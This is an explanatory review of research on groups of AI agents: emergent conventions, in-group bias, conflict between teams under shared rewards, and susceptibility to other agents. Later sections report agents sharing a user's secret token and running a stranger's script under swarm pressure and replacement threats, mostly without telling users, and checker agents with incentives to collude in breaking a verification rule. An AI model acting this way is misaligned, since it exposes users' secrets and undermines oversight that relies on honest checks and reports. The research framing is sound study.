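Agents that can't see the whole group may still settle on a shared convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired random members of groups of 24 copies and asked each to name a letter from a list of ten. The prompt offered each player 100 points if the pair's letters matched and took away 50 if they didn't, so this joint bonus rewarded only the pair, not the group. Agents remembered their last five encounters but didn't know they belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by the fifteenth round, after about 30 encounters per agent. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

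The winning letter was often predictable, even when individual agents began without a preference. Llama 3.1 70B, choosing between Q and M, picked M 50.8% of the time on its first turn, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. But after playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85% of the time, whereas when the order was reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Because every agent was a copy with this imbalance, the group drifted towards M.

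*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) follows this drift in much larger groups. The researchers used the same game with two words and recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five encounters. They could then simulate thousands of agents by looking up these probabilities instead of running the model each time. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models.

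GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no initial preference. The share of simulations that ended with everyone using "African" nevertheless rose with the size of the group:

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky matches can establish either word in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so the model's small imbalances decide the result. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

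Larger groups were more predictable in this experiment, whereas De Marzo and colleagues' larger groups were less able to agree. Flint and colleagues point out that the settings are fundamentally different, because their agents learn only from individual encounters, while De Marzo's agents see everyone's choices. Both studies used groups of copies of one model, so neither shows what would happen in a group of different models.

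A settled convention can also be fragile. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter and measured how many it took to convert the rest of the group. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. A group's conventions may therefore make it hard for a stranger to work with at first, but a few persistent strangers may be able to change them easily.

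### Agreement as evidence of team training

Copies of a model can match one another's choices, follow a majority and develop conventions without any training on a shared reward. Agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence that a group reward caused it. If team-trained agents agree on 95% of choices and copies of the same model without that training agree on 90%, observing one agreement raises the odds that the agents had team training by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The same caution applies to the conventions that agents invented on their message board during the July 2026 attack, since nearly all of those agents were copies of one model.

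Comparing separate training runs that start from the same base model would be more informative. If agreement comes from the base model, agents from different runs should agree about as often as group-mates do. If the agents in each run developed their own convention, they should agree less often with agents from other runs. A small difference wouldn't rule out an effect of training, because training can lead agents in every run to the same convention, as happened when Forkel and colleagues used a larger bonus, so researchers would also need to test the untrained model.

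Tasks that require agents to take different roles are a better test of learned coordination than tasks that require them to match, at least for models whose copies tend to choose the same role before team training. If two such copies reliably divide a job after training, without messages or assigned roles, they have probably learned to do so. They might divide it just as readily with an agent they hadn't trained with, though, so this result alone wouldn't show that their convention works only inside the group.

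## Favouring group-mates over outsiders

Suppose coding agent A has learned, under a shared reward, to repair other agents' code whenever they ask. A could be following at least three rules: help any agent, help agents like itself, or help whoever advances its own task. During training, every agent that asks is a group-mate, resembles A and shares A's score. All three rules earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one A learns. The rules produce different behaviour only when A meets an outsider or the scoring changes.

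| Who asks A for help | "Help any agent" | "Help agents like me" | "Help whoever advances my task" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group-mate whose tests count towards A's score | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| A group-mate whose tests no longer count | Helps | Helps | Refuses |
| A stranger with nothing A needs | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| A stranger whose code A's program depends on | Helps | Refuses | Helps |

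Only the second rule is in-group favouritism, so a test for it should use help that doesn't benefit the helper. What A treats as "like me" also matters, because its group-mates in training may have shared its group name, writing style and weights, and A could have learned to respond to any of these.

Agents don't always learn the rule that earns the most reward. In *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, agents could choose partners by colour, which correlated with quality, or by past behaviour. Choosing by behaviour would have earned more, but most agents never learned to do it, partly because it required gathering information about each partner. An agent that needs useful partners may therefore come to prefer partners that look a certain way.

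### A preference learned from colour

In a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, Köster and colleagues showed that such a preference can develop even when colour predicts nothing. They trained eight red and eight blue agents. Each had its own neural network with random initial weights and saw its surroundings as an 88 × 88 pixel image. The agents collected three kinds of resource and could then interact in pairs. The reward for an interaction was proportional to the dot product of the two agents' inventories, calculated by multiplying their amounts of each resource and adding the results. For an agent holding (5, 1, 0), the dot product would be 20 with a partner holding (4, 0, 1) but only 4 with a partner holding (0, 4, 1). Partners therefore did best when they had collected the same resources, and their own colours made no difference to the reward.

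Each agent learned from an individual reward. Both partners gained from an interaction, but no agent received a reward for the success of other agents of its colour.

The agents trained in two settings, one where all eight players had the same colour and one where the colours mixed. The researchers varied the ratio in the mixed setting from 8:0, which meant no contact, to 4:4. Every 5 million steps, they copied an agent, turned off the copy's learning, and gave it the test described earlier, a forced choice between a red agent and a blue one. They measured group bias as the distance from an even split, so the maximum was 0.5.

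Agents of both colours preferred their own colour. The bias was greatest when the groups never met and shrank as contact increased (F = 600.3, P < 0.001). This test overstates the certainty of the result because it treats agents from the same training run as separate observations, although they had learned from one another. However, the researchers repeated the default condition, with a 6:2 ratio, four more times. During training in that condition, agents interacted with their own colour more often than expected by chance, even when they were in the minority.

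Köster and colleagues conclude from further variations that the bias comes from familiarity. An agent has more rewarding encounters with its own colour early on, so it learns sooner that approaching that colour brings rewards. The bias was smaller when the groups were two similar shades of purple, and very high when a wall let the groups see each other but not interact. It disappeared when most of the map had only partners of the other colour, except among agents that never met the other group. Enough rewarding contact with the other colour removed the bias, though unlearning it took longer than acquiring it.

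The same result might have arisen if each group had developed its own convention about which resource to collect. If red agents had all collected one resource and blue agents another, an agent would have earned more with its own colour. The researchers therefore reran the experiment with only one kind of resource in each episode, so the groups had no choice of resource to agree on. They regard this control as ruling out separate conventions.

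Unfamiliarity also made it harder to tell outsiders apart. In another version, each agent had one distinctive pixel, and one agent of each colour was a bad partner because interacting with it froze both agents for longer. When the delay was moderate, agents learned to avoid the bad partner of their own colour more reliably than the one of the other colour. Runs with a larger gap also had more group bias, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.58 across two sets of 13 runs, possibly because agents that couldn't recognise the bad individual avoided its whole group. Agents trained with equal contact were unbiased, but they still had more interactions with their own colour when the researchers placed them among biased agents.

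This experiment shows that agents can come to prefer their own group without a shared reward. The preference only affected whom they approached, though, and no agent gave anything up to help another. This preference may be closest to the third rule in the table, with colour serving as a mistaken guide to which partner would bring a reward. Agents that train only with their group-mates are in much the same position as the agents in the 8:0 condition, so they could develop a bias even if the developer scored each of them separately.

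### Groups that exist only in a label

Language models may also have learned group bias from human text. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models to complete sentences with openings such as "We are" and found patterns of bias similar to those in people. In *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, Savcisens (2025) considers the training data the likely source. However, the sentence-completion task didn't test whether models treat group-mates better than outsiders.

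Psychologists use the minimal-group method to isolate the effect of group membership on how people treat each other. The method removes almost everything else that normally comes with membership. In the early 1970s, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted people into two groups by trivial criteria, such as which abstract paintings they preferred, and had them divide rewards between members of the two groups. The participants favoured their own group, although the groups had no history and no conflicting interests.

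In 2026, several researchers applied versions of the method to language models, but none trained the models on a shared reward. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, let agents from six model families interact for 500 turns and varied whether they could see group labels. When the labels were visible, the agents directed more trust-building actions towards their own group. According to Chen, another paper by Lee found that arbitrary labels also produce favouritism in a single allocation. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) replaces the labels with similarity between the agents' assigned personas, which is closer to "help agents like me".

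A slight bias in individual agents can have quite different effects in a population. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 100 agents that exchange opinions on yes-or-no questions. Agreement builds trust, and agents move towards the opinions of those they trust and away from the opinions of those they distrust. The researchers gave each agent one of two labels and made some agents biased, so that a biased agent perceives

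agreement = actual agreement + b, if the speaker has the same label

agreement = actual agreement − b, if the speaker has the other label

The population could split into camps that matched the labels or into camps unrelated to them, depending on b and the share of biased agents. The model shows that testing agents one at a time can't predict which kind of division will develop, but it doesn't explain where the bias comes from, because the researchers built it in.

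### What agents have seen their group do

Chen's experiments examine where the bias comes from. They cover about 4,400 small societies of agents, with eight agents each in the main runs, running on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Before making the test decisions, the agents build up a history over ten rounds in which each divides points between a member of its own group and a member of the other.

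As with GPT-4.1 mini, a label mattered less and history mattered more for most models once agents could keep points. Among the 12 OpenAI models with a large label effect when agents could not keep points, the median effect fell from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2 when they could. History increased favouritism on 13 of the 15 models, by about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of them, and the effect extended to strangers who carried the group's label. In all the published minimal-group studies of language models that Chen found, agents could not keep points, so these studies may overstate the effect of a label alone.

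To find out what the agents learned from their history, Chen wrote the histories instead of letting the agents produce them. In some histories each group favoured itself, in others everyone divided points equally, and in others the agent's own group favoured the other group. In another kind, the groups favoured themselves, but the group-mate in the test had been stingy towards the agent and the outsider in the test had been generous. The table gives the points for the group-mate minus the points for the outsider when agents could keep points and saw no labels in the test.

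| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone divides equally | Own group favours the other | Stingy group-mate, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All the models favoured the outsider after seeing their own group do so. A fixed preference for group-mates would not produce this reversal. Familiarity would not either, because the amount of contact with each group did not change. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe. When an individual's record conflicted with the group's behaviour, the 11 stronger OpenAI models followed the individual's record, while the four smallest still favoured the group-mate.

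Conformity can conceal a model's potential for favouritism, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. In the societies that developed without a script, it divided points equally in 590 of 592 replies, so its copies never saw anyone favour a group. But it favoured its own group after reading a scripted history in which others had done so. The difference was 4.96 points when the history contained only others' allocations, and 0.23 when it contained only its own. Claude Opus 5.5 was less symmetrical, copying generosity towards the other group but barely copying favouritism towards its own.

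Agents could also appear loyal to a group when they only recognised individuals. With the group labels hidden, many agents still favoured former group-mates, but this favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models when Chen gave the candidates new names. With the labels visible, new names made no difference on 11 models. Agents also readily transferred their preference to a new group. After a scripted move, agents on 14 models favoured a stranger with the new group's label over one with the old group's label, although agents on some models still rewarded old group-mates who had treated them well.

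These results make it harder to predict what team-trained agents would do. Agents that have only seen group-mates help one another could copy that behaviour by helping only their own group or by helping anyone who asks. Both would fit the agents' history and their reward.

### Humans as outsiders

If agents favour other agents, the people they deal with may become the outsiders. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, using 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Each agent played a pupil at a boarding school and chose among 13 ways to divide points between two others. Column 7, the middle option, gave both recipients the same number of points, and lower columns gave more to the first recipient. When the pair included one member of each group, the first recipient was always the agent's group-mate. In the version where one recipient's gain equalled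 the other's loss, column 7 gave each recipient 12 points, while column 4 gave the first 15 and the second 9.

| Outsider's loss for each point the group-mate gains | Two group-mates | Group-mate and agent from the other group | Group-mate and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| About 1 | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About ½ | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents favoured their group-mates over other agents, most strongly when this hurt the outsider least. The favouritism disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only when it believes a human is present. When they made the agents doubt that the humans were real, the favouritism returned. In the equal-loss version, the average column fell from 6.72 to 6.38, and a more persistent doubt in the agents' memories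 lowered it to 3.05.

The explanation is plausible, but the agents may have favoured their group in the hope of similar treatment, since they were told in the prompt that their own outcome depended on how others allocated points to them. They were also playing schoolchildren, and it isn't clear how a model in that role would interpret being told that only the other group is human. The experiment used one small model, and the humans in it only received points, so it doesn't show how agents treat a person whose instructions they are following.

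Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, measured whom agents believe rather than whom they reward. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven other participants all giving the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time.

| Difference between the groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
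|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colour names | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

The models followed other AI systems more often than unlabelled participants, but they didn't follow humans significantly less often than unlabelled participants. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to defer to people, or that the models may already have assumed the unlabelled participants were human. Even so, a wrong majority of AI systems misled the models more often than a wrong majority of humans did.

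A correct answer from the other group could make the models more likely to agree with their own group's wrong majority. Their agreement rose to 21.4%, averaged over the three kinds of group, whereas in similar experiments with people a single correct answer reduces agreement with a wrong majority. The increase was smallest when the correct participant was human. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects. Agreement was then 6.7% without labels, 8.1% with a majority from the model's own group and 5.6% with a majority from the other group. Neither labelled rate differed significantly from the unlabelled rate.

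### Could it be role-play?

A model told "You are in Group Blue" may favour its group because the prompt seems to call for it. Language models are trained on text about people taking sides, and probably on accounts of minimal-group experiments, so they might act like loyal members without any tendency to favour one agent over another in real work. Some of Chen's results support this objection. With the prompt's original wording, GPT-4.1 mini gave all ten points to one side in more than half of its decisions. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" reduced this share to 25%, and letting the agent keep points reduced it to zero. In two other models, writing "team" instead of "group" raised the label's effect to the maximum when giving points took nothing from the agent.

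In two comparisons, Soffer and colleagues tried to avoid role-play by giving models their real identity, either as an AI system or as a member of their own model family. Group identity still mattered, which is evidence against the simplest form of the role-play objection. But the researchers also told the models in the prompt that they were taking part in a group study, and the models discounted outsiders most when the groups had meaningless colour names.

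Chen's reversed histories provide a stronger reply. A model acting out the usual result of a minimal-group experiment should favour its own group, yet the models favoured the other group after seeing their group-mates do so. They could still have been playing a more flexible role, such as a member who follows the group's customs. Agents might also be playing a role outside the laboratory, since developers routinely give them roles and team names. An agent that overpays a seller because it is acting as a loyal teammate costs its user as much as one with a lasting preference. Whether the agent is playing a role matters more for predicting whether a new prompt would stop the behaviour.

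The objection doesn't apply to Köster and colleagues' agents, which had no language and had never encountered human behaviour.

### Reward, familiarity or human habits

A shared reward, familiarity and patterns inherited from human text could each lead agents to favour their group. The experiments differ in which of these causes they can rule out.

| Experiment | Shared reward | Familiarity | Human patterns |
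|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | Excluded | Supported | Excluded |
| Chen, label without history | Absent from the experiment | Excluded | Possible |
| Chen, scripted histories | Absent from the experiment | Can't explain the reversal | Possible |
| Wang and colleagues | Absent from the experiment | Excluded at the start | Possible |
| Soffer and colleagues | Absent from the experiment | Excluded | Possible |

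The experiment didn't train the language models in teams, but their developers may have trained some of them that way beforehand, so the influence of team training can't be ruled out. Such training is unlikely to explain the label effects, though, because names like Blue and Gold don't correspond to any group whose members shared a reward.

Training on human text is the best available explanation for favouritism that appears as soon as a model reads an arbitrary label, but it doesn't make such favouritism inevitable. In Chen's tests, a label alone had almost no effect on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which also learned from human text. The tendency to copy a group's behaviour may also come from human text, so Chen's explanation is compatible with this one.

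Favouritism towards group-mates may have other causes. Gray, Rand and colleagues, in *The Emergence of "Us and Them" in 80 Lines of Code*, simulated identical agents that returned favours and extended their relationships through mutual contacts. The agents formed groups whose members cooperated with one another and defected against outsiders, although they had no common identity.

A shared reward could work through any of these causes. It makes encounters with group-mates rewarding, which is how Köster and colleagues' agents acquired their bias. It also encourages group-mates to help one another, which gives agents behaviour to copy. To separate the reward's direct effect from familiarity, researchers would have to give agents equally frequent and rewarding contact with outsiders during training. If the favouritism disappeared, the shared reward would have mattered mainly because it determined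 whom the agents came to know. Testing the same model before the shared-reward training, as the favouritism index requires, would account for any favouritism it had learned from human text.

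## Rivalry between groups and dealings with strangers

In the public-goods game, a shared reward led agents to contribute to a common pot when each would otherwise have left the contributing to others. The same kind of reward can cause conflict when agents' efforts to help their own group harm another.

### Two teams on one computer

Suppose two teams of four coding agents run on the same computer, and each agent can spend either one unit of effort or none on claiming processor time for its team. An agent that spends the unit loses 1 point. Its team gains 3 points, split equally among all four members, and the rival team loses 3 points, also split equally.

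As in the public-goods game, a unit of effort lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.25 but raises its team's total by 2. Agents that learn from individual rewards therefore make no effort, and all eight end with 0. Agents that learn from a shared reward all make the effort. Each then loses 1 through its own effort, gains 3 from its team's efforts and loses 3 to the rival team's, and so ends with −1. The free-riding that developers hope to prevent with a shared reward had kept the teams out of a contest that leaves every agent worse off.

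| What each member of a team ends with | Rival team makes no effort | Rival team makes full effort |
|---|---|---|
| Own team makes no effort | 0 | −3 |
| Own team makes full effort | 2 | −1 |

A team's members end up 2 better off if they all make the effort, whatever the rival team does, but both teams would do better if neither made the effort. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the two teams.

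A partly shared reward has the same problem, because it also leaves out the rivals' loss. Any τ above 1/3 still makes agents contribute to their own group, which here means fighting.

If the developer instead adds the rival team's payoff to the shared reward with a weight of w, a unit of effort changes the reward by 2 − 3w, so agents stop making the effort once w exceeds 2/3. A smaller weight doesn't change what agents do in this game. At w = 0.5, a unit of effort still raises the reward by 0.5, and all eight agents still end at −1.

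If a unit of effort costs c, brings the team b and takes h from its rivals, agents stop making the effort once w, the weight on the rivals' payoff, exceeds (b − c)/h. With h = 2.5 the threshold is 0.8, so agents with a lower weight continue even though their effort destroys more than it creates. Only w = 1 makes agents stop exactly when the harm to the rivals exceeds the team's net gain. At that weight all eight agents share one reward, so each learns from a noisier score. The developer must also be able to measure the rivals' payoff, which may be impossible when the rivals are another company's agents or members of the public.

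Competitive training can do the reverse. OpenAI Five's reward subtracted the enemy team's average, which corresponds to w = −1. A unit of effort in the example would then be worth 5 to the team. Training would also favour actions that only harm the rivals. An action that loses the team 1 and the rivals 3 changes the reward by −1 at w = 0 and by +2 at w = −1. Agents under a competitive reward therefore gain from the harm itself, which under a plain shared reward is a side effect of helping the team.

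### Rival groups of people

Bornstein introduced a game of this kind for experiments with people, the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* describes a version with two groups of three, in which each player decides whether to contribute. A contribution helps the player's own group and causes the other a loss. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma used for comparison, a contribution helps the group and harms nobody. Bornstein and Ben-Yossef found more cooperation within groups when the groups were in conflict. Self-interest kept the individually rewarded agents in the example out of the conflict, but it evidently restrained people less, who also have preferences that the game's payoffs don't include.

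Those preferences could be a wish to help one's own group or a wish to hurt the other. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* points out that the two can't be separated in many conflicts, because taking part both helps one's own group and hurts the other. A later version of the game, which *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* also uses, adds a way to help one's own group without harming anyone. Players can keep their tokens, put them in a pool that only helps their own group, or put them in a pool that also harms the other group.

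In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) gave this choice to football fans and supporters of political parties. People were mostly reluctant to harm the other group unless the division between the groups was moral. Greater enmity made them more hostile only in a version where hostility meant withholding help. Much of what looks like hostility in the original game may therefore be loyalty among players who could not help their own group without harming the other.

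The harmless option matters for agents too. Suppose the coding agents can also spend 1 on tidying their own program, which brings their team 3 and takes nothing from the rivals. Under a plain shared reward, tidying and claiming processor time both gain 2, so agents have no reason to prefer either, and chance events early in training may decide which they learn. Any positive weight w on outsiders makes tidying the better choice, while any negative w favours the harmful option. When agents have a harmless way to help their team, a developer therefore needs to give outsiders only a little weight. People seem to give outsiders some weight already, but one can't assume that agents do.

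Researchers could adapt the human experiments to find out. The model in *Do Intergroup Conflicts Necessarily Result from Outgroup Hate?* has a separate parameter for how a contribution affects the other group. Researchers could vary that parameter while holding the gain to the agents' own team constant. Agents indifferent to outsiders would work equally hard at every level of harm. Hostile agents would work harder as the harm increased, and agents that gave some weight to outsiders' interests would work less.

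### When altruism and hostility evolve together

Evolutionary theorists have asked how people came to combine altruism, meaning sacrifices for fellow group members, with parochialism, meaning hostility to outsiders. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, set out the rules of a simulation that starts with 20 groups of 26 agents. At first, every agent is tolerant and none is altruistic. When two groups meet, the probability that the meeting is hostile is

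1 − (share of tolerant agents in the first group × share in the second)

A hostile meeting leads to war with probability Δ, the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists. The group with the larger share wins with probability ½ + ½Δ and otherwise draws. Parochial altruists on both sides may die in the war.

Suppose 90% of one group and 50% of the other are tolerant, and everyone else is a parochial altruist. The meeting is hostile with probability 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Since Δ = 0.4, the probability of war is 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, and the second group wins 70% of wars. According to *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* (2007), neither altruism nor parochialism could have survived alone under the conditions early humans probably faced, but they could have evolved together because parochialism provoked conflicts and groups with both traits did well in them.

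This result depends on conflict between groups affecting which traits spread. Agents trained on a shared reward don't need such conflict to learn altruism, because the reward already favours sacrifices that help the group. Training would reinforce hostility only if hostility raised the group's score, as it might if a developer trained many teams against one another and kept the winners.

The simulation also assumes that two groups never go to war when they have equal shares of parochial altruists, because Δ is then zero. The two teams of coding agents are evenly matched but fight anyway, because each gains from fighting whatever the other does. Choi and Bowles offer a reason to expect loyalty and hostility to reinforce each other, but their rules can't predict when teams of AI agents would fight.

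### Matches between teams of language models

Researchers at the start-up investor Y Combinator and at Olam Labs had teams of language models compete at Bed Wars, a game in which each team defends its own base and attacks the other's, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*. Ten agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol played ten running on Claude Opus 5.5. The GPT agents devised more aggressive and elaborate strategies, while the Claude agents were more defensive. When a fault stopped the agents from breaking blocks, the GPT agents diagnosed it and shared workarounds, but several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible.

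In Mindustry, a strategy game, the GPT team won six of seven matches. Two equally strong teams would produce a score at least this lopsided about one time in eight, so the result is only modest evidence of a difference in strength. The researchers thought that the GPT agents behaved more like a hive, whereas the Claude agents had a single leader but made decisions democratically. Agents cooperated less well without an opposing team. Fifty GPT-6.1 Sol agents with three hours to build a civilisation became cautious after zombies attacked on the first night, and four of them spent 11 minutes appointing someone to apply one piece of fertiliser.

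These matches used existing models without varying their training, so they can't show what effect a shared reward had. The teams also ran on different models, which could explain the difference in aggression. Attacking the other side is part of Bed Wars, so an agent that does it well isn't necessarily hostile to outsiders in general.

Researchers could check whether hostility outlasts a contest by running a favouritism test after it ends, with a former rival among those asking for help. If the agents gave the former rival less help than they gave a stranger, the hostility would have lasted. OpenAI Five's training rewarded harm to opponents, but its victories show only how the agents behaved during the contest.

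Agents that learned to attack only when they saw an opposing team might stop attacking when the match ends. But if training has made agents hostile to a familiar name or style, removing that hostility may take further training, as removing the colour bias did in Köster and colleagues' agents.

### Training with many kinds of partner

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) from Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team did the opposite and trained agents against a wide range of opponents. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. In each round, both players earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. Each agent learned from its own reward, so the experiment did not test shared rewards.

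A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent. Each fixed opponent had one probability of cooperating in the first round and a separate probability for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew these five probabilities at random. The learning agents received no label for their opponent, so they had to work out its strategy from its moves.

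The researchers used two learning methods. One, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own actions. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value Q of each action. It then chooses action a, after a history of play x, with probability

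π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) · exp(β · Q(x, a))

where p is the network's prediction of what the agent would normally do and β sets how strongly the estimated value changes it.

With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, averaged over ten random seeds. They ended in mutual defection when the researchers either removed the fixed opponents or described each agent's opponent to it at the start, giving the five probabilities for a fixed opponent or a marker for a fellow learner. Being able to identify a fellow learner therefore didn't make agents loyal to it.

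Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to mutual extortion. Agents that have to identify their opponents learn to adapt during a game, and an opponent can exploit this. Suppose an extorting agent always defects after its partner defects, but cooperates 70% of the time after its partner cooperates. A partner that always cooperates averages 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 per round, while the extorter averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. The partner would average about zero if it always defected, so it does best to cooperate even though the extorter earns more.

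The researchers tested the explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed opponents and found that it adapted to them within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 with PPI and 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Finally, they paired two extorting agents and continued training. Each agent's pressure made the other more cooperative, first within games and then through changes to its weights. The PPI pairs moved towards cooperation, but some of the A2C pairs later returned to defection.

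The experiment involved two players and used small recurrent networks, which summarise everything they have seen in 128 numbers. Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could get the same effect with standard algorithms such as GRPO, using partners that differ in their prompts, fine-tuning or underlying policies. That is plausible because language models also adapt to their context, but this experiment didn't test it.

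Since the two coding teams face a prisoner's dilemma, they might learn from a similar mixture of opponents to leave each other alone and end at 0 instead of −1. Each team would have to meet its rivals repeatedly and notice how they respond, and its four members would have to act together. Weis and colleagues' experiment does not show whether teams could learn this.

Training against a mix of opponents protects only outsiders that can retaliate. Against an opponent that always cooperates, an agent earns 2 per round by defecting and 1 by cooperating, so it does best by defecting. Partway through mixed training, Weis and colleagues' agents often defected against fixed opponents that didn't return cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection. A person who can't see what an agent is doing, or can't respond to it, is in a similar position to the opponent that always cooperates. Counting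 that person's losses in the agent's reward would protect them more directly than adding more kinds of opponent.

### Trusting strangers too readily

An agent can also harm the people it works for by trusting an outsider. Suppose acting on another agent's message gains 1 if the message is honest and loses 10 if it is malicious. If a share q of messages is malicious, acting on all of them gains (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q on average, which is positive when q is below 1/11, or about 9%. When all the agents in training share one reward, they have no incentive to mislead one another, so q is close to zero and training can reinforce trust however large the possible loss is. To learn whom to trust, an agent needs to meet some dishonest partners and have some way of recognising them.

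The July attack on Hugging Face prompted AE Studio, a software and research company, to test how readily coding agents trust strangers. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping a token secret. They could join a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but only by handing over the token and running a setup script. AE Studio compared this with an ordinary help forum.

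| | Shared the secret token | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forum | 2% | 0% |
| Forum with the swarm of agents | 15% | 24% |

Agents were more likely to run the script when the prompt included a threat to replace any that failed (34%, against 19% without the threat). In another test, the instructions didn't mention the forum, yet 80% of agents opened it and 59% signed up, according to Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*. About 6% then posted the token and 10% ran the script.

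Running a stranger's script means trusting the stranger's code, but an agent could trade its user's secret token for help without trusting the other agents at all. Of the three rules that agent A might have learned, "help whoever advances my task" fits both actions at least as well as "help any agent". The comparison also isolates the swarm's influence only if agents on the ordinary forum made the same demands. If nobody there asked for the token, some of the difference comes from being asked.

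The models differed widely. GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request from the swarm in 50 trials, though a true compliance rate of up to about 6% is compatible with that result. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked secrets, and the providers' content filters cut short the trials of two other models. The overall rates could therefore have been much higher or lower if AE Studio had chosen different models.

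Most agents disclosed what they had done only when asked. Only 19% of those that shared the token told their users without prompting, and 13% of those that ran the script did. When asked directly, all of the first group and 93% of the second admitted it.

AE Studio varied the forum and the threat but did not vary the rewards used to train the models. The results are consistent with Redwood Research's suggestion that training as subagents makes models open to influence from other models, but an agent trained alone might make the same trade if it cared enough about finishing the job. To separate these explanations, researchers would again need versions of one model trained on individual and on shared rewards. If researchers also trained a version with some dishonest partners, they could check whether team training can preserve an agent's caution towards strangers.

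## Rule-breaking and policing inside groups of language models

Developers can guard against a careless or misled agent by having another agent check its work, but this protects users only if the checker follows the rules even when it could gain by breaking them. Three experiments from 2026 show what language models do when they can gain by breaking a rule or taking an unfair advantage. In the first, pairs of agents earned a joint bonus. In the second, rivals played for their own scores. In the third, run by Google DeepMind, a hundred copies of one model competed for credit. All three used existing models without further training, so they show how agents respond to the incentives they are given, but not how training on a shared reward changes them.

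### A joint bonus for breaking the rule

The checking game in *Sticky Collusion* comes from Shi, Zhang and Yang's *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Two agents running on the same model play ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as testing Python code or extracting records. The two then exchange messages over five rounds, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule requires a complete log, which never fits through the channel, so agents must reject. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the logs averaged 5,289 characters, while an agent could send at most 1,000 per episode.

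The joint bonus ignores the rule and depends only on whether the verdicts are right. As *PROVE* sets it out, the pair earns 10 points for each agent that accepts correct work or rejects incorrect work. If agents do their tasks correctly 87% of the time, the average bonus per episode is:

| Verdicts | Average joint bonus |
|---|---|
| Both agents reject, as the rule requires | 2.6 |
| One accepts and the other rejects | 10.0 |
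| Both accept | 17.4 |

Each acceptance adds 7.4 points on average, whatever the other agent does. An agent rewarded only for its own verdicts would gain the same 7.4 points by accepting, so the incentive to break the rule comes from grading verdicts by their outcome, not from sharing the bonus. Sharing the bonus also gives each agent a reason to persuade the other to accept.

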